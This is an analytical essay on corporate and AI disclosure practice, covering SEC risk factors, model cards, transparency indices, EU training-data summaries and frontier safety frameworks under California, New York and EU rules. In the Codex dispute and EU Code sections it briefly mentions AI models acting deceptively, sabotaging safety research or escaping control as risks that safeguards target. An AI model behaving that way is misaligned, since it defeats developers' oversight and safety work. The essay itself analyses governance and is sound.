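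A company can satisfy the first two requirements by moving old paragraphs under the new heading and writing two more pages, without learning anything new about its risks. The SEC presumably hoped that companies would cut generic text rather than label it, but labeling takes very little effort, and a judge may still count the paragraph as a warning. The change from "most significant" to "material" may even have encouraged longer lists, because a company can have many material risks but only a few most significant ones.

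Early evidence on the SEC's amended risk disclosure rules is discouraging. Deloitte and the University of Southern California reviewed 88 large companies in March 2021 and titled their report *Many companies struggle to adopt spirit of amended SEC risk disclosure rules*. Deloitte and USC (2021) advised companies to stop listing generic risks, which the rules already discouraged. Katten's *Risk Factor Disclosures Should Not Create More Risk for Companies* reports that risk factors have become longer and more numerous since the amendments.

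That growth does not prove that the rule failed, since companies also had new risks to disclose. In a later review from the same series, *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024), 20% of companies reported three or more AI-related risks. Risk factors might have grown even faster without the amendments. Testing this fairly would require a comparison group, which is hard to find because the rule applies to nearly every listed company.

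The SEC is now considering a different approach. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), Atkins invited comments on how to stop requiring immaterial disclosure. Cooley's *SEC Chairman Atkins Talks “Risk Factors” Reform* describes two of Atkins's ideas. One is a shared list of risks that come with any investment, such as natural disasters, which companies could refer to instead of writing their own versions. The other is a safe harbor for companies that do not discuss how they might be affected by a publicized event that is likely to affect most companies. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) explains changes to another part of Regulation S-K, on executive pay, that the SEC formally proposed in November 2026.

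A shared list would make it pointless to copy the most generic risks, and anything a company added would stand out. The safe harbor is more doubtful. The US Chamber of Commerce supports it as a way to reduce the burden of disclosure, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate*. Norges Bank Investment Management, which invests Norway's oil fund, replied that when many companies share a risk, investors most need to know how each one is exposed and what it plans to do. For example, a safe harbor that let companies say nothing about earthquakes would hide how much more an earthquake threatens a company with one factory on a fault line than a company with 50 factories elsewhere.

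### Warning of a risk that has already happened

Standard wording is most misleading when a company warns that something "could" happen after it already has. For example, a retailer whose customer data was stolen a month ago might write that hackers could steal it. The warning is literally true, because hackers could steal the data again, but a reader would reasonably conclude that no theft had happened yet. Cazier and colleagues read 145 rulings against companies, and in 20 of them the judge gave this kind of reason.

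Facebook's annual report for 2016 warned that misuse of its users' data could harm its business, but the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already improperly obtained data on millions of users. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit allowed shareholders to sue over the warning. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without ruling on it. *Clarifying the Legal Standard for Risk Factor Disclosures* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) reports that courts remain split on when a company must disclose that a risk has materialized.

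Katten argues that some of these courts are wrong, because risk factors exist to reduce liability and should not create it. Companies might well write less if every warning could become evidence against them. Langevoort (2019) explains in *Disasters and Disclosures* that, under fraud law, a company has no duty to disclose a risk until it has said enough to put that kind of risk "in play". A lawyer could conclude that it is safest to say little about any particular danger. But a company that knows an event has happened can avoid liability for a misleading "could" by saying so, which is a small burden.

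The SolarWinds case shows how a general warning can survive a court challenge when more precise statements do not. SolarWinds makes Orion, software that businesses and government agencies use to manage their computer networks. In December 2020, it announced that attackers had inserted a vulnerability into some versions of Orion (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds*, 2024). The SEC sued in 2023, claiming among other things that the company's risk factors were boilerplate that concealed known weaknesses, and that it should have updated them after two customers reported suspicious activity.

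Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed those claims in July 2024. He found that the risk factors had adequately warned investors of the risk of a serious attack, and that the two incidents did not oblige SolarWinds to rewrite them. He let the SEC pursue a fraud claim about a security statement on the company's website, which described its password rules and controls on who could access its systems. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether that statement was fraudulent.

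The website made reassuring claims about existing practices, while the risk factors warned of what might go wrong. A company's lawyers could easily overlook this difference and conclude that they should keep everything general. A company that describes its controls precisely and accurately has much less to fear than one that exaggerates them. Still, a vague statement is harder to prove false, so a lawyer who cannot check every password rule has good reason to prefer one.

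Engelmayer also gave two reasons for not requiring more detail. Describing a risk as specifically as possible may backfire, he wrote, by "arming malevolent actors with information to exploit", and it can mislead investors, who may assume that the risks a company describes in detail are more serious than the ones it mentions briefly. These are good reasons to leave an unpatched flaw out of an annual report, but much weaker reasons for writing that an attack "could" occur when one already has. A company can disclose that attackers entered its network without explaining how they got in.

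## Model cards and transparency reports: what happened when examples and forms were supplied

AI developers can publish a model card without anyone's approval, so they have had few rulings or comment letters to learn from. In 2025, a group of academics offered them something similar, a form with 100 questions and a sample answer to each. Seven companies filled it in, and the academics scored the results.

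The form belongs to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team based at Stanford University started in 2023. A foundation model is a large AI model that can serve many purposes, such as the ones behind chatbots. The team calls each question an indicator and gives a company one point if its answer discloses enough. The indicators include how much energy training took, who tested the model for risks and how many people use it.

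### IBM and the example answers

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. The average fell from 58 points in 2024 to about 41, but IBM rose from 64 to 95, the highest score in the index's history.

This was the first year the researchers supplied example answers. They found that companies' answers were more standardized than in earlier years and attributed this to the examples. The resemblance was strongest at IBM, where almost every answer matched the examples' formatting. The paper does not print the examples beside IBM's answers or measure the similarity, so this finding rests on the scorers' judgment. The scorers were well placed to notice a shared format, but it is less certain that the examples caused it, because the researchers also pressed companies that year to write self-contained answers instead of pointing to other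 documents. That would have made the answers more alike anyway.

IBM did more than copy a format, because its answers contained facts that no example could have supplied. It estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, with $4 million spent on processing data and $2 million each on trial runs to choose settings, the main training run, and later training. An example could have shown IBM how to break down the cost, but IBM had to work out the amounts itself. Only one other company, Writer, disclosed what its model cost. IBM was also the only company to name the sources of its licensed training data, and the only one to release code that lets outsiders train and run its model.

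Other answers are less impressive on a close reading. IBM listed its model's scores on seven kinds of risk, from 0.81 for leaking personal information to 0.87 for deception (higher is better). The scores the paper quotes are labeled Granite 3.0, but the index was assessing Granite 3.3. IBM may have had good reason to think the results carried over, but a reader who saw only the list of numbers could easily miss the difference.

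Companies could also earn some points without disclosing the information requested, by stating that they lacked it and naming whoever held it. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to other businesses, both explained that they knew little about how those customers used their models. This rule gives companies a reason to admit a gap instead of hiding it, but another company could learn to give the same explanation without first checking what it knows.

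IBM's rise therefore combined imitation and substance, and several things besides the examples could have contributed to it:

- Only nine of the 100 indicators were the same as in 2024. The team wrote 55 new ones and reworked 36, so IBM's two scores come from substantially different tests. The team made several indicators stricter, which makes the rise more impressive, but some of the new ones may have suited IBM.
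- IBM chose to take part. The team approached 23 companies and only seven agreed to write reports, down from 14 the year before. The team compiled reports on six others from public sources.
- Companies could revise their answers after seeing their first scores. On average they clarified or corrected about 19 answers, and scores rose by almost ten points.

Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, partly because they could reveal things outsiders could not have found. They also seem to have been more open to begin with. Six indicators depend on something the company has released, such as code or a log of changes to the model, so filling in a form makes little difference to those scores. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points on these indicators, compared with 3.5 for the others.

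The other six companies that used the form provide a useful check on what the examples achieved. Writer rose from 56 points to 72, but AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored lower than in 2024, and Meta fell from 60 to 31. A sample answer evidently helps a company that wants to disclose something, but does little to persuade one that doesn't. Wan and colleagues print pairs of answers to questions that stayed the same, including these:

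| Company and question | Answer in 2024 | Answer in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs: size of the training data | 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) | None |
| OpenAI: who provided the computing power | Microsoft Azure | None |
| Meta: type and number of chips | 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips | 7.38 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, with no number of chips |
| Amazon: how it manages new versions | Numbered versions, with notice to customers and time to switch | No public protocol, but each model has a "lifecycle stage" |

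Meta's 2025 answer is longer and looks more technical than its earlier one, but it omits half of the requested information. A reader who judged answers by their detail might well prefer the newer answer. In another pair, Mistral's answer changed from open to closed weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) only because its newer model was closed.

### Raising the standard for a point

Earlier editions of the index had given points for some nearly empty answers. A company could earn a point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities", so "text generation", which describes every language model, could count toward it.

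In 2025 the team instead required a list of the capabilities that the company had specifically optimized for during post-training, when developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of data. Seven of the 13 companies met this standard. Others listed what their models could do without making clear whether they had trained the models to do it.

The new wording makes an empty answer harder, but not impossible, to write. Many developers train their models to write code and solve math problems, so a company could copy a rival's list and probably be roughly right. The scorers compared each answer with the criteria and did not audit training records.

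Another change made the wording of a disclosure matter less. The team now counts an evaluation as reproducible only if the company publishes the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat it. Only AI21 Labs and IBM did this for capability tests, only IBM did it for risk tests, and no company did it for safeguard tests.

### The EU's form for training data

Companies can ignore the index, but the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The summary is partly meant to help people such as writers and artists find out whether a developer used their work, so that they can enforce their rights. Developers must follow a six-page template that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, published in July 2025. It has sections on the model, the sources of data and how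 the developer processed the data.

The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the law gave the AI Office power to enforce it only from August 2, 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, broke the template into 242 checks, including separate ones for the developer's name and contact details. An evaluator scored each check 0, 0.5 or 1, with more weight for important questions. They combined the results into two scores. The transparency score covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness score covers whether people can easily find and understand it.

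By January 2026 they had found only four summaries, plus a Microsoft file with a similar structure. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements. No developer could yet have faced a penalty, so the count is weak evidence of how well the duty works when enforced.

| Model and developer | Transparency: the document itself | Transparency: public data sources | Transparency: overall | Usefulness: overall |
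|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Swiss AI Initiative | 87.0% | 100% | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik, SpeakLeash | 88.9% | 86.9% | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2, Bria AI | 70.4% | 100% | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3, Hugging Face | 69.0% | 96.1% | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4, Microsoft | 87.0% | 3.7% | 33.3% | 24.5% |

The first column covers things like the document's metadata and how closely it follows the template. Microsoft's file for Phi-4 scored as well there as the Apertus summary, which had the best overall scores. But the Phi-4 file revealed almost nothing about public data sources, and scored zero for transparency about data from websites and users. Microsoft answered one factual question about its training data with a statement it could have made whatever data it had used, writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

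Microsoft never labeled the file as its legally required summary, and the researchers were unsure whether it was meant as one, so it may be unfair to treat it as a failed attempt to comply. Still, someone looking for the summary in the model's online repository would find this file, recognize the headings and probably assume it was the summary.

High scores in the study should also be read with care, because they measure how well a developer filled in the parts of the form that applied to it. Bria's summary says it trained only on licensed data, and the template requires relatively little information about such data. Bria could therefore score 87% for transparency while telling readers much less about its data than a developer with more complicated sources. Hugging Face lost points for putting information about synthetic data in the wrong field. That penalty is reasonable if the goal is to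 make summaries comparable, but it means the scores depend on how closely a summary follows the template as well as on how much it discloses.

Blankvoort and colleagues advise developers to follow the template "ideally exactly" and recommend the Apertus summary as a model. Developers now have an example with a published grade. They can easily copy its layout, but to match its 100% score for public sources, they will have to know where their own data came from.

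### Missing documents, empty fields and empty answers

Some developers in these studies published no document, some left fields blank, and some filled fields with uninformative text. A legal duty to publish may solve the first problem, and a form that rejects blank fields may solve the second. Both can make uninformative text more common, because a developer with nothing to report still has to write something.

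Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share an AI model, provides evidence about all three on a much larger scale. It displays a model's README file as its model card, and gives authors a template and instructions. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) reports that in October 2022, 32,111 of the 74,970 models on the site, or about 43%, had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

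The site has since grown about thirtyfold. Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, counted 2.3 million models in December 2025. About a third of them (753,881) had no card, down from more than half. Many of the missing cards may matter little, since the models are probably experiments that nobody else uses. A large company leaves far more people uninformed when it publishes no training summary for a popular model.

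Liang and colleagues also measured how often authors filled in each section of the cards that did exist:

| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Authors mostly described how they had built the model and left out what it did badly. They usually have the training details at hand but may have to run new tests to write about limitations. The software that produced these figures searched for keywords, so it could count a section as filled even if the section contained very little.

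Some standard text was still informative, however. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 matched the template of a tool that builds models, drafts part of the card automatically and tracks carbon emissions. If the tool inserts a separate emissions estimate for each model, the sections can, like the standard bank privacy form, use identical wording and still give different information.

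No comparable count of sections exists for 2026, but word frequencies suggest that many fields are still blank. Bajcsy and Keyrouz counted the words in nearly 1.6 million cards. Excluding common words such as "the", the four most frequent were "information", "needed", "model" and "optional". Hugging Face's template marks blank fields with "More Information Needed", so many card authors probably never replaced it.

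This complicates the study's main measurement. The researchers compared the cards with draft templates from a consortium run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Their similarity measure is 1 when two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they share no words. The result was 0.447, apparently a moderate level of agreement. A card left as an untouched template contains only headings and instructions, which naturally share vocabulary with another template, so it could score higher than a card that describes an unusual model in its own terms.

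The score is not evidence that authors imitated NIST's drafts either. The drafts date from September 2025, only three months before the researchers downloaded the cards, so most authors could not have seen them.

The study's comparison of headings is somewhat more informative. Of 39 very popular models, 56% had a card with at least one heading that resembled one in the draft template for training data, compared with 35% of 92 models with more ordinary download counts. One matching heading is a very weak test, though, and the text below it may still be a placeholder.

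Popular models also have longer cards. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, studied 66,909 models on Hugging Face in February 2026. The most downloaded tenth had cards with a median length of 451 words, compared with 234 for the bottom 80%. Successful developers may have more time to write, but a better card may also attract users. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found a moderate increase in downloads relative to similar models. Developers therefore have some reason to write a card, but the experiment does not show whether users wanted a list of limitations or just instructions.

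### Why empty answers are hard to count

*Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) checked 132 documents against 22 yes-or-no questions based on the original proposal for model cards. Only four of the 22 types of information appeared in more than half of the documents. About 35% discussed ethics or bias, but fewer than 10% described a process for dealing with ethical problems, and fewer than 10% gave any measurements.

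The gap between these figures consists largely of answers like that of one company, which said it had tried to avoid bias by "not including demographic data in the model". The company did not say what it counted as demographic data or whether it had tested the result. Other information, such as postcodes, can lead a model to treat groups differently, so leaving out demographic data does not guarantee that the model is unbiased.

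Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, which detects people, bags and faces in images, is far more useful. It warns that the model may not perform well on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, in dark lighting, or when something hides more than 20% of the object. A user who expects these conditions can decide against the model. Nvidia would also have to rewrite the warning if a new version performed well in dark lighting.

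The researchers wanted to judge how well each document described its model, but the raters disagreed too much, so they recorded only whether the information was present, which raters could do more reliably. Anyone who scores many disclosures has the same incentive, because a scorer can quickly confirm that an ethics section exists, whereas two experts may disagree about whether it says anything worthwhile. A system that counts sections will give an answer like Nvidia's the same credit as a vague one.

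The index's results under stricter criteria suggest that scorers can require more of companies without disagreeing more often. Two people scored every answer in 2025 and agreed 89.4% of the time, up from 85.3% in 2024. Some of the increase may have come from scoring companies that disclosed less overall, because two scorers can easily agree about a company that discloses nothing.

A refusal, even a boilerplate one, is less misleading than an answer that leaves out the requested information. Anthropic used one standard sentence for 27 indicators, stating that the information was proprietary, and Amazon acknowledged that it did not publicly disclose information for 33. These statements are unhelpful, but readers are unlikely to mistake them for disclosures. A hurried reader might, however, think that AI21 Labs had answered the question about its environmental impact. In 2024 the company estimated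 that training took between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. In 2025 it gave no figure and wrote instead that its computing providers had "active sustainability and carbon offset programs".

### Prompting authors while they work

The template and training materials from Hugging Face had little effect on their own. Bhat and colleagues found that Hugging Face's model cards contained about as much of the recommended information as ordinary documentation on the code-sharing site GitHub that never mentioned model cards. They concluded that authors need encouragement while building a model, and made a tool called DocML to provide it.

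DocML works inside the notebook software that many data scientists use to write and run code. It displays the sections of a model card beside the code, explains what belongs in each one and links to good examples. If an author tries to export a card with empty sections, DocML lists them and suggests filling them in. It also links parts of the card to the code they describe.

The researchers tested DocML on 16 people who had shared models before. Each participant received some code and a poor model card for it, then had to choose a model, develop another and update the card. Three of the eight who used DocML added information about ethics, and none of the other eight did. The additions were specific to the model. All three reported that it used sensitive information such as race or ethnicity, and one also discussed how it could affect two groups of people.

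This is encouraging but weak evidence. Even if the tool made no difference, there was a 10% chance that all three people who wrote about ethics would be in the group that used it. The participants also worked for about an hour under observation, with no employer to worry about what they might admit. A company's lawyer might respond to the same prompt with a sentence saying that the company follows all relevant laws.

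DocML did not help people notice incorrect statements. The researchers had given everyone a card that contradicted the code in three places, including the training settings, so each group of eight had 24 errors to correct. The participants with DocML corrected nine, and those without it corrected ten. DocML could detect an empty section, but participants still had to compare completed sections with the code themselves.

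## Frontier safety frameworks: does the same argument apply?

While a model card mostly describes an existing model, a frontier safety framework mostly describes what its developer will do later, for example if tests show that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody can check such a promise when the developer publishes it, and the developer can word it so that almost any later decision would satisfy it. California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives the developer a new reason to use such wording.

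Three texts set out what these frameworks should contain. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's Code of Practice, which dates from July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act.

### What the three texts require

SB 53 requires a framework from developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the developer must publish the framework, comply with it, and describe in it how the developer "approaches" ten topics:

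1. Using national, international and industry standards
2. Setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing models against them
3. Applying mitigations based on those assessments
4. Reviewing the assessments and mitigations before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
5. Using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
6. Updating the framework
7. Protecting unreleased model weights
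8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. Governing the company so that staff carry out these processes
10. Managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models

The developer decides what to write under each heading. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk roughly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It does not specify how capable a model must be before the developer has to hold it back, or which mitigations are good enough.

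California's governor called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York copied its ten topics almost word for word. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) changes the sentence that introduces them, so that a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic. In California, a developer could arguably describe its approach to outside testing by writing that it values outside testing, but that statement would poorly meet New York's requirement. New York also lets a new state office write further rules.

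The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes further by requiring a signatory to justify its choices as well as describe them. The signatory must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behavior. For each risk, it must define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must also describe the mitigations each tier would require and estimate when its models will reach the next tier.

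| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Law from January 2027 | Voluntary |
| Content | Description of ten topics | Detailed description of the same ten | Description, justification and measurable tiers |
| Who can read the framework | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The AI Office in full; the public in summary, where necessary |
| Largest fine for breaking one's own framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None in the Code itself |

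### Partial protections and an unofficial specimen

None of the three texts gives a developer a safe harbor for publishing a framework that covers the right topics. The Code comes closest. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than they would have if they proved compliance by other means. But under the Code's own terms, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the AI Act. A signatory therefore gains a good argument that it complies, much like a taxpayer whose facts resemble those in a revenue ruling.

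One part of the Code works more like a safe harbor. The Code presumes that a signatory has defined responsibilities clearly if it has filled certain roles, such as a board committee that oversees the risks and an executive who monitors how the company manages them but does not run research or products. A company could meet much of this by handing out titles, as the second warehouse operator did when it made a finance manager its safety officer. But the presumption covers only the duty to define responsibilities. A separate measure requires the company to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

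The Code also excuses a developer from some work, such as publishing a summary of its report on a new model, if that model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences. This gives the developer a reason to pick benchmarks on which the new model does no better. The Code limits this by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks and by withdrawing the exemption if the developer has other reasonable grounds to think the risk has grown.

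No official specimen of a safety framework appears to exist as of December 2026. The Commission offers a form for the Code's transparency chapter but not for safety frameworks. Developers do have an unofficial specimen, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR wrote it in the voice of an imaginary developer and put it in the public domain. It marks which passages derive from the Code and which from SB 53, so a lawyer can see at once which requirement each paragraph addresses.

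METR warns readers that it does not believe the example is state-of-the-art or "reduces risks to acceptable levels". It also left gaps in the example, such as a bracketed instruction for the developer to justify when during training it will run extra tests. A developer has to know something about its own models to fill that gap properly, though it could copy most of the surrounding text without that knowledge.

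### The argument in four premises

Developers would have good reason to write to the template if four things were true:

1. A document that covers the listed topics wins acceptance or protects its developer.
2. The reviewer sees mainly the document.
3. A developer can cover the topics without having the practice.
4. Developers gain by doing so.

In California and New York, a framework that covers the required topics gives its developer only modest protection. No official approves the framework before the developer releases a model. Covering the topics keeps the developer from violating the requirement to publish a compliant framework, but the developer can still break the law by not following what it wrote.

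The EU's AI Office is more likely to question what a framework contains. CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that, at a July 2026 meeting, the office told signatories to use "marginal-risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. These clauses let a developer consider going further because a competitor may have released something unsafe. Signatories also agree to read the Code in light of its purpose, which could work as a mild substance override. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* promises early leniency, explaining that the office would treat signatories as acting in good faith if they had not implemented everything immediately after signing.

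### What the reviewers can see

In California, the reviewer mainly sees documents. SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but most kinds of incident on the law's list involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a developer that skipped a test it had promised to run might have nothing to report. Developers also send the office summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law protects staff who report violations, and they may be the only people who know that the developer skipped the test.

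The AI Office sees more, because a signatory must give it the unredacted framework within five business days of approving it and must also send a report on each model. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the office asks. A developer can't tailor those samples the way it can tailor a paragraph about its testing program. But it still chooses most of the tests and writes the report. Independent auditors and assessors embedded in a company can examine more than the documents the office receives.

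### Covering a topic without the practice

A developer can address the first topic on California's list, the use of standards, while revealing very little. In its June 2026 framework, xAI (2026) names two well-known standards for managing AI risk and writes that it evaluates them during annual reviews and integrates them into its "benchmarks and safeguards". This may accurately describe a serious process, but xAI names no benchmark or safeguard in that passage that changed as a result, so a reader cannot tell whether the reviews are thorough or cursory. The December 2025 version opened with a sentence that revealed even less, stating that the framework complies with SB 53 (xAI, 2025).

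In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI looked for such gaps systematically. They scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best answer to each criterion |
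|---|---|---|
| Governing the company's risk decisions | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so their standards could all fall together.

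These scores are good evidence that a company can publish a recognized safety framework while promising very little, but much weaker evidence that the practices are missing, because a company may do more than it promises. The standard is also demanding, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power, which have had decades to work out their methods. They were not scoring compliance with California's ten topics, so a framework that scored 18% could still satisfy SB 53.

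In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) reached a harsher conclusion about a single document. They examined which actions OpenAI's voluntary policy allows, encourages and demands, and found that it guarantees no mitigation. This finding, too, concerns OpenAI's promises rather than its conduct.

A company could also tailor its safety framework to the SaferAI study. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, Stelling and colleagues publish a score, the quotations that support it and suggestions for improvement. They want companies to adopt their competitors' best practices, and calculate that a company that adopted all of them would score 54%, three times the median. But they assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, so a company that copied the wording without adopting the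 practices could get much the same score.

### When a company weakens its promises

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had made their commitments weaker or less specific in later versions without clear justification. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company learned something or just wanted fewer constraints.

However, a weaker promise can make a framework more accurate. Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, concludes that, on balance, being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow. If a company has already decided that it will not pause, deleting the promise to pause makes the text more accurate. The company would still lose points under a scoring system that counts promises.

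The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between February and July 2026. Companies that wrote about Covid-19, by contrast, left their paragraphs alone after the facts had changed. But frequent revision is a good sign only if it keeps the text in line with what the company does. A company can also revise its promises to suit a decision it has already made, and the changelog would look similar in both cases.

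SB 53 makes such changes easier to notice. A large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not have to announce the change in advance or persuade anyone that the justification is adequate.

### Why a fine can encourage vague promises

Developers benefit from vague promises if precise ones are more likely to get them fined. SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to comply with its own framework. A company at the law's revenue threshold of $500 million a year earns $1 million in less than a day, so breaking a promise could easily cost it less than delaying a model by a week.

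Let b be the chance that a developer later breaks a promise because keeping it has become inconvenient, and F the fine. Let p be the chance that the state proves the breach if the promise was precise, and v the chance if it was vague. A vague framework carries its own risk, because the state might argue that it does not describe the developer's approach at all. Let n be the chance that this argument succeeds. If both violations carry the same fine, the vague promise costs less when

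nF + bvF < bpF, or n < b(p − v)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is 20%, p is 50%, v is 5% and the fine is $1 million. The expected fine for breaking the promise is then $100,000 if the promise is precise and $10,000 if it is vague. The developer does better with the vague promise unless the chance of a penalty for vagueness itself is above 9%.

The size of the fine cancels out, because tripling it would make a developer more reluctant both to break a precise promise and to make one. If the fine were large enough, the developer would keep every precise promise it made, but it would still have a reason to promise less to avoid the expense of keeping its promises. New York's lawmakers cut their maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. In this model,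 that cut affects vagueness less than the requirement to describe each topic "in detail", which raises n.

SB 53's good-faith exception adds to the problem because it does not cover breaking a framework. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with a framework, but excuses a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that sincerely promised a test, and then found that the test did not work, has no stated defense, although the attorney general might choose not to sue and the penalty depends on how severe the violation is. A careful lawyer would therefore add "where appropriate" to the promise.

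The same words can bind a company more tightly in Europe than in California. The Code often uses "appropriate", which its glossary defines as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating the risk. A signatory that promises appropriate safeguards therefore has to be able to explain why they are enough. A developer that uses the word in its California framework without defining it can decide for itself which safeguards are appropriate.

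### An alleged breach in California

A dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex shows how unclear wording can help a developer. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. OpenAI's voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, calls for special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project argued that the model had reached the high-risk threshold and that OpenAI had apparently released it without those safeguards.

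OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, according to Fortune (2026). It also conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to the safety report released with the model, which clarified when the safeguards applied. Someone who had read only the framework could not have known which interpretation the company would follow.

OpenAI probably did not write the ambiguous passage to avoid a fine, because it published that version of the framework in April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law. The case is better evidence of how much ambiguity can help a developer than of why the passage was ambiguous. The violation remains an allegation, and only California's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

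### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has since published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. The company designates it as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. The table compares it with the *Preparedness Framework*, which remains in use.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary, 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
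|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To set out OpenAI's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law | To meet "baseline legal requirements" |
| Releasing a dangerous model | No release at the "High" threshold until OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" the risks | No release if the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, unless further measures "sufficiently minimize risk" |
| Developing a dangerous model | Safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, whatever the plans for release | A model with acceptable remaining risk may get approval for further development and internal use |
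| Safety Advisory Group (internal) | Oversees the framework and recommends safeguards | Helps to inform the written justification for accepting a risk |
| Mass manipulation | Not treated as a critical risk | Listed as a systemic risk, without tiers |

The promises about release are almost the same, and both depend mainly on the word "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a close reading of the voluntary policy, had already called the policy's standard for models at the High threshold "super vague". The promise was therefore already loose before the law.

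The promises about development differ more. The voluntary Preparedness Framework requires safeguards once a model reaches the Critical threshold, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The legal document's section on safety mitigations contains no equivalent. OpenAI has not withdrawn the promise, since it described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach when it announced the legal document. But it may have put the promise in a document that California can't fine it for breaching.

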